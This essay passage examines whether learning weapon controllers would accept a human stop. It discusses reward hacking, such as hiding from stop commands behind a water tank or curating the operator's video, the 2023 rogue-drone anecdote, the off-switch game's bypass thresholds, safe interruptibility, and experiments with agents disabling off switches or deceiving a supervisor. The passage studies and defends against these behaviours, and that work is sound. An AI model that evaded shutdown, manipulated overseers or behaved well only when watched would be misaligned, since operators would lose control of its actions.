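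Avoiding duplicate reviews makes sense because a weapon held up in review can't protect anyone from a drone. But officials may judge a change by its size. Switching the depot robot from consent to veto rewrites only one row of its state table, yet it means the operator's silence allows the robot to fire instead of preventing it. A better test would count a change as material if it adds a state, a transition or a new way to meet a condition for firing. Engineers could check for most of these by comparing the old and new state tables.

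## Whether a learning controller will accept the switch

Comparing state tables shows which transitions a weapon's software allows, but a learning program can make the switch useless without adding a transition. It might learn to keep the robot where stop commands don't reach it, or to show the operator only pictures that look threatening.

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and gradually favours the actions that score best. Suppose engineers train the depot robot this way in a simulator, with one point for every figure it hits. Ten figures appear, and the simulated operator orders the robot to hold fire on three of them. In the open, the robot receives the orders and scores seven. Behind a water tank that blocks the radio, it scores ten. Training will therefore favour parking behind the tank, even if the program has no fear of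 being switched off.

A penalty of 20 points for each shot after a hold order changes nothing if the simulator counts only the orders the robot received. If it counts every order the operator sent, the robot's score behind the tank falls to −50.

Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that if a system treats its goal as settled, any chance that a human will override it reduces how much of that goal it can expect to achieve, for almost any goal. The system then has a reason to weaken the override if that takes little enough effort. Even a system designed to protect people could ensure that they never use their veto, since this need not hurt anyone. Clark acknowledges that researchers dispute how common such settled goals are in real systems.

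Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, is more sceptical, arguing that a system may have several goals, including respect for human wishes, so it won't necessarily resist a stop just because staying on would serve one of them. This is a fair point about AI systems in general, but it gives little reason to expect a weapon trained only to maximise hits to accept a stop, because its designers have left out the other goals.

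### The drone story of 2023

The best-known account of a weapon resisting a hold order describes an event that never happened. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference held in London on May 23 and 24, 2023, which Robinson and Bridgewater summarised in *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*.

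In the summary that Willison (2023) quotes, a simulated drone had to find and destroy anti-aircraft missile sites, and a human made the final decision on each strike. Training had reinforced destroying the sites, so the drone treated "no-go" decisions as interference and attacked its operator. In 98.7 The River's *It looks like the machines are already taking over* (2023), the drone then destroyed the communications tower that the operator used to control it. Defence Connect's *Skynet goes rogue* described all this as a test.

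Hamilton then corrected the story, saying it was a thought experiment from outside the military. "We've never run that experiment", he said, according to the correction quoted in Daily Kos' *AI Drone Operator Frags Its Commanding Officer*. He added that the Air Force had not tested any weaponised AI this way, in reality or in simulation, but he still considered the outcome plausible.

The story is therefore no evidence that a drone would attack its operator, or of how often one might, though it does illustrate how a reward can omit something its designers care about. The story also depends on how the switch works, because killing the operator would help the drone only if silence counted as permission or if the learned software could fire without permission. A drone that needed a "go" for each strike would be unable to fire at anything once its operator was dead.

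Designers could award points only for strikes that the operator approved. Attacking him or the tower would then earn no points, but influencing his decisions might still raise the score. If showing him only the most threatening frame of each video raised approvals from seven in ten to nine in ten, training would favour showing him only that frame.

### The Off-Switch Game

A different approach is to make the robot uncertain about its goal. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, model a robot that tries to maximise value for a human but doesn't know exactly what the human values. It has three choices:

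- Act at once, bypassing the human.
- Propose the action and wait while the human either allows it or switches the robot off.
- Switch itself off, which is worth 0.

Suppose the depot robot calculates that firing has an 80 percent chance of being worth +10, because the figure is a raider, and a 20 percent chance of being worth −20, because he is a guard. Acting alone yields an average of

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4

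A perfect judge would allow the good shots and stop the bad ones, so waiting yields

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

Waiting is better by four points because the robot learns something from the operator's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational human, waiting is never worse than the other two choices, and strictly better whenever the action might be either good or bad. But the human's choice has to depend on the action's value, because a random stop would give the robot no reason to wait.

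Real operators make mistakes. If the operator makes the wrong choice in a fraction *e* of cases, whether the figure is a raider or a guard, waiting yields

0.8 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.2 × 20 × *e* = 8 − 12*e*

This falls to 4, the value of acting alone, when *e* is one third. If the operator errs more than one time in three, the robot does better by bypassing him. A more confident robot reaches that point much sooner:

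| Operator's error rate | Value of waiting if the robot is 80% sure (acting alone: 4) | Value of waiting if it is 99% sure (acting alone: 9.7) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 9.9 |
| 2% | 7.8 | 9.7 |
| 10% | 6.8 | 8.9 |
| 33% | 4 | 6.5 |
| 50% | 2 | 4.9 |

A robot that is 99 percent confident has an incentive to bypass any operator who errs more than about 2 percent of the time. This is dangerous if the confidence is misplaced, as it would be if the classifier's training data included no guards in borrowed coats.

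Whether the robot benefits from waiting for approval also depends on the kind of mistake the operator makes. If he approves everything, waiting is never worse than acting alone, because the robot ends up taking the same shots. If his only mistake is to stop good shots, the robot does better acting alone once he blocks more than half of them. In the model, the robot therefore has a reason to bypass an overly cautious operator but not a careless one.

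Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a robot shouldn't always defer to a human. In their example, a self-driving car is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and it would be irresponsible to offer the child an off switch. An army is unlikely to want its armed robots to judge whether a soldier is fit to switch them off.

### Objections to the game

The result assumes that the robot already tries to serve the human's interests. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) makes this objection and calls building such a robot a difficult open problem. The result doesn't apply to a robot that is rewarded for hits.

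According to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), a robot that is too uncertain asks so often that it is of little use, but it has less reason to let an irrational human switch it off if it is too certain. Learning can shift this balance. If the depot robot learns from a thousand of its operator's decisions, it may become surer of what he wants and have less reason to wait for him.

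The game also assumes that waiting does no harm. If the delay lets raiders through the fence and loses the robot five points, waiting for a perfect judge yields 3 points, and the robot does better by firing at once.

Finally, the human in the original game knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop that assumption. In their example, an assistant program helps someone delete files. Only the human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the deletion code is of the old or new type. All four combinations are equally likely:

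| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human's best policy is to allow the code on version 2.0 and stop it on version 1.0, which yields an average of 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and waits only on new code, the average rises to 1.75. So under the best policy, the assistant sometimes acts without asking the human, even though the human is perfectly rational and shares its goal. Garber and colleagues also found that giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less.

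The depot case is similar, because the robot's thermal camera may show a weapon that the operator can't see, while only he knows that a patrol is due. If the robot could send him everything it observed, it could always leave the decision to him without loss, but a narrow radio link may not carry that much.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes a small set of goals meant to guarantee that a system accepts correction even in an adapted version of this game. Thorstad argues more simply that an urgent request to stop is itself evidence that continuing would be harmful. A robot that took this into account would have more reason to obey, provided it gave weight to the harm.

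### Learning methods that ignore interruptions

In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong study whether repeated interruptions distort what a system learns. In their example, a warehouse robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside, which its owner considers more important. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside, a human shuts it down and brings it in, so it gets no reward. The average reward for working outside falls to 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors.

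They call a system safely interruptible if it eventually learns to act as though nobody would ever interrupt it again. It then has no reason either to avoid interruptions or to seek them. Two standard learning methods differ on this point:

- Q-learning values an action by its immediate reward plus the value of the best action available next. If a human forces a different action, the estimate still uses the best one, so the interruption doesn't lower it.
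- Sarsa uses the action that the robot actually takes next, including a forced one. It therefore learns that some places lead to interruptions and may avoid them. Orseau and Armstrong correct this by having it use the action it would have chosen itself.

The proof requires that the environment be finite, that the robot be able to reach every situation from every other, and that it try every action in each situation infinitely often. Interruptions also have to fail occasionally during learning, or the robot may never explore enough. Under one schedule that satisfies the proof, with its constant at the highest permitted value, pressing the button would still fail about 7 percent of the time after a million steps. That failure rate is too high for a live gun, though acceptable in a simulator.

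The guarantee also holds only in the long run, and it assumes the designers chose the right reward. A robot rewarded for hitting guards would keep learning to hit them, even if it never learned to avoid the stop button.

It isn't clear that every learning method can be made safe this way. Orseau and Armstrong leave the question open for methods that search directly for a good policy (a rule for choosing actions). *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) lists one such family, policy-gradient methods, as unsafe without modification.

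*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) reports a further drawback, found by training simple programs on two small grids. In one, a program could disable its off switch to avoid interruptions. In the other, a program could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves became random.

| Learning method | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
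|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Sarsa, corrected | No | Yes |
| Sarsa, uncorrected | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies, which keep the policies that score best | Yes | No |

The agents that left the switch alone also failed to avoid the whisky, because their training methods ignored anything that changed their chosen actions. A depot robot trained with one of these methods might learn nothing from a slipping gun mount that spoiled its aim. Langlois and Everitt note that designers can avoid this problem if they can represent damage to the program as part of its environment and a human's stop as a change to its action.

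An army can avoid part of the problem by finishing the controller's training before it fields the weapon. Orseau and Armstrong point out that a policy that has stopped learning is easy to interrupt, since interruptions can no longer change it. But the policy may already have learned to avoid interruptions during training.

### Putting the stop outside the learned part

In *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Colijn and Podar (2025) argue that participants in the international talks trust human control too much, because a weapon may resist a shutdown that conflicts with its mission. In their scenario, commanders try to recall a unit as a crisis calms down, but it disregards the order and keeps operating because its objective is to "defend at all costs".

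The scenario is invented, and the paper supports the claim with earlier theoretical work, not an experiment on a weapon. It also argues that the promised advantages of these weapons depend on classifying targets. Software that only labels an image "tank" or "truck" cannot resist a recall. The argument about resistance is stronger for software that also chooses where the weapon goes and when it fires.

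The best reply is that the stop doesn't have to pass through the learned software. If a separate receiver can cut the depot robot's firing current, the gun stops whatever the controller has learned. Hardware cut-offs and runtime monitors both work this way, but a controller could still learn to affect whether anyone uses the stop, or whether the monitor reacts:

| What the controller might learn | Protection outside it | What remains |
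|---|---|---|
| To ignore stop commands | A separate receiver cuts the firing current | Ordinary faults in the receiver |
| To stay where the radio doesn't reach | A timer blocks the gun when heartbeats stop | The robot may leave its post |
| To show the operator only threatening pictures | Video goes straight from the camera to the operator | The controller may still aim the camera |
| To fool the program that checks its actions | The checking program follows fixed rules | Facts that fixed rules can't capture, such as surrender |

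There is some experimental evidence for the last danger. Langlois and Everitt cite earlier work in which a learning program found inputs that defeated a filter on its actions. That filter was also a learned program, which is a good reason to keep the final check on a gun simple.

The heartbeat timer also removes the incentive to destroy the communications tower in the drone story. If the drone can't fire without a working link, it can't score any more hits once the tower is gone.

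### How far fielded weapons resemble these models

The robots in these models choose among actions by expected reward, and one of those actions affects the switch. Most publicly described weapons work differently. Patriot's software in 2003 followed programmed criteria, and a typical terminal-guidance drone only matches images. When such a drone continues toward its target after losing its link, it does what its designers intended, and nothing suggests that it learned to avoid its pilot's control.

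Weapons that select their own targets, as Russia's V2U reportedly does, come closer to a controller that might resist its switch, but they can recognise and rank vehicles without planning how to deal with an operator. A swarm controller would resemble one much more closely if engineers had trained it in simulated battles to maximise hits and it could choose its own routes and decide what to report. Manufacturers publish little about how they train their software, so outsiders can't rule out that some weapon already works this way.

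Robots that take their plans from a language model, like the hospital robot in Chepuri and Srivastava's example, are a separate case because the model may retain behaviors from its earlier training. In experiments, some leading AI models have resisted shutdown in some situations, though Thorstad considers the evidence too limited to show that future systems would do so when a catastrophe was at stake.

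Testers could look for such behaviour before a weapon enters service by putting a radio shadow in the simulator and comparing how often the robot enters it when hold orders are common and when they are rare. A clean result would be reassuring but not conclusive, because a program can behave differently in simulation and in real use. In another of Langlois and Everitt's experiments, a supervisor ran each program in simulation and, if it exploited a flaw in its reward there, stopped it in the real task. In all 100 training runs, evolution strategies produced a program that behaved properly in the simulation and exploited the flaw in the real task.
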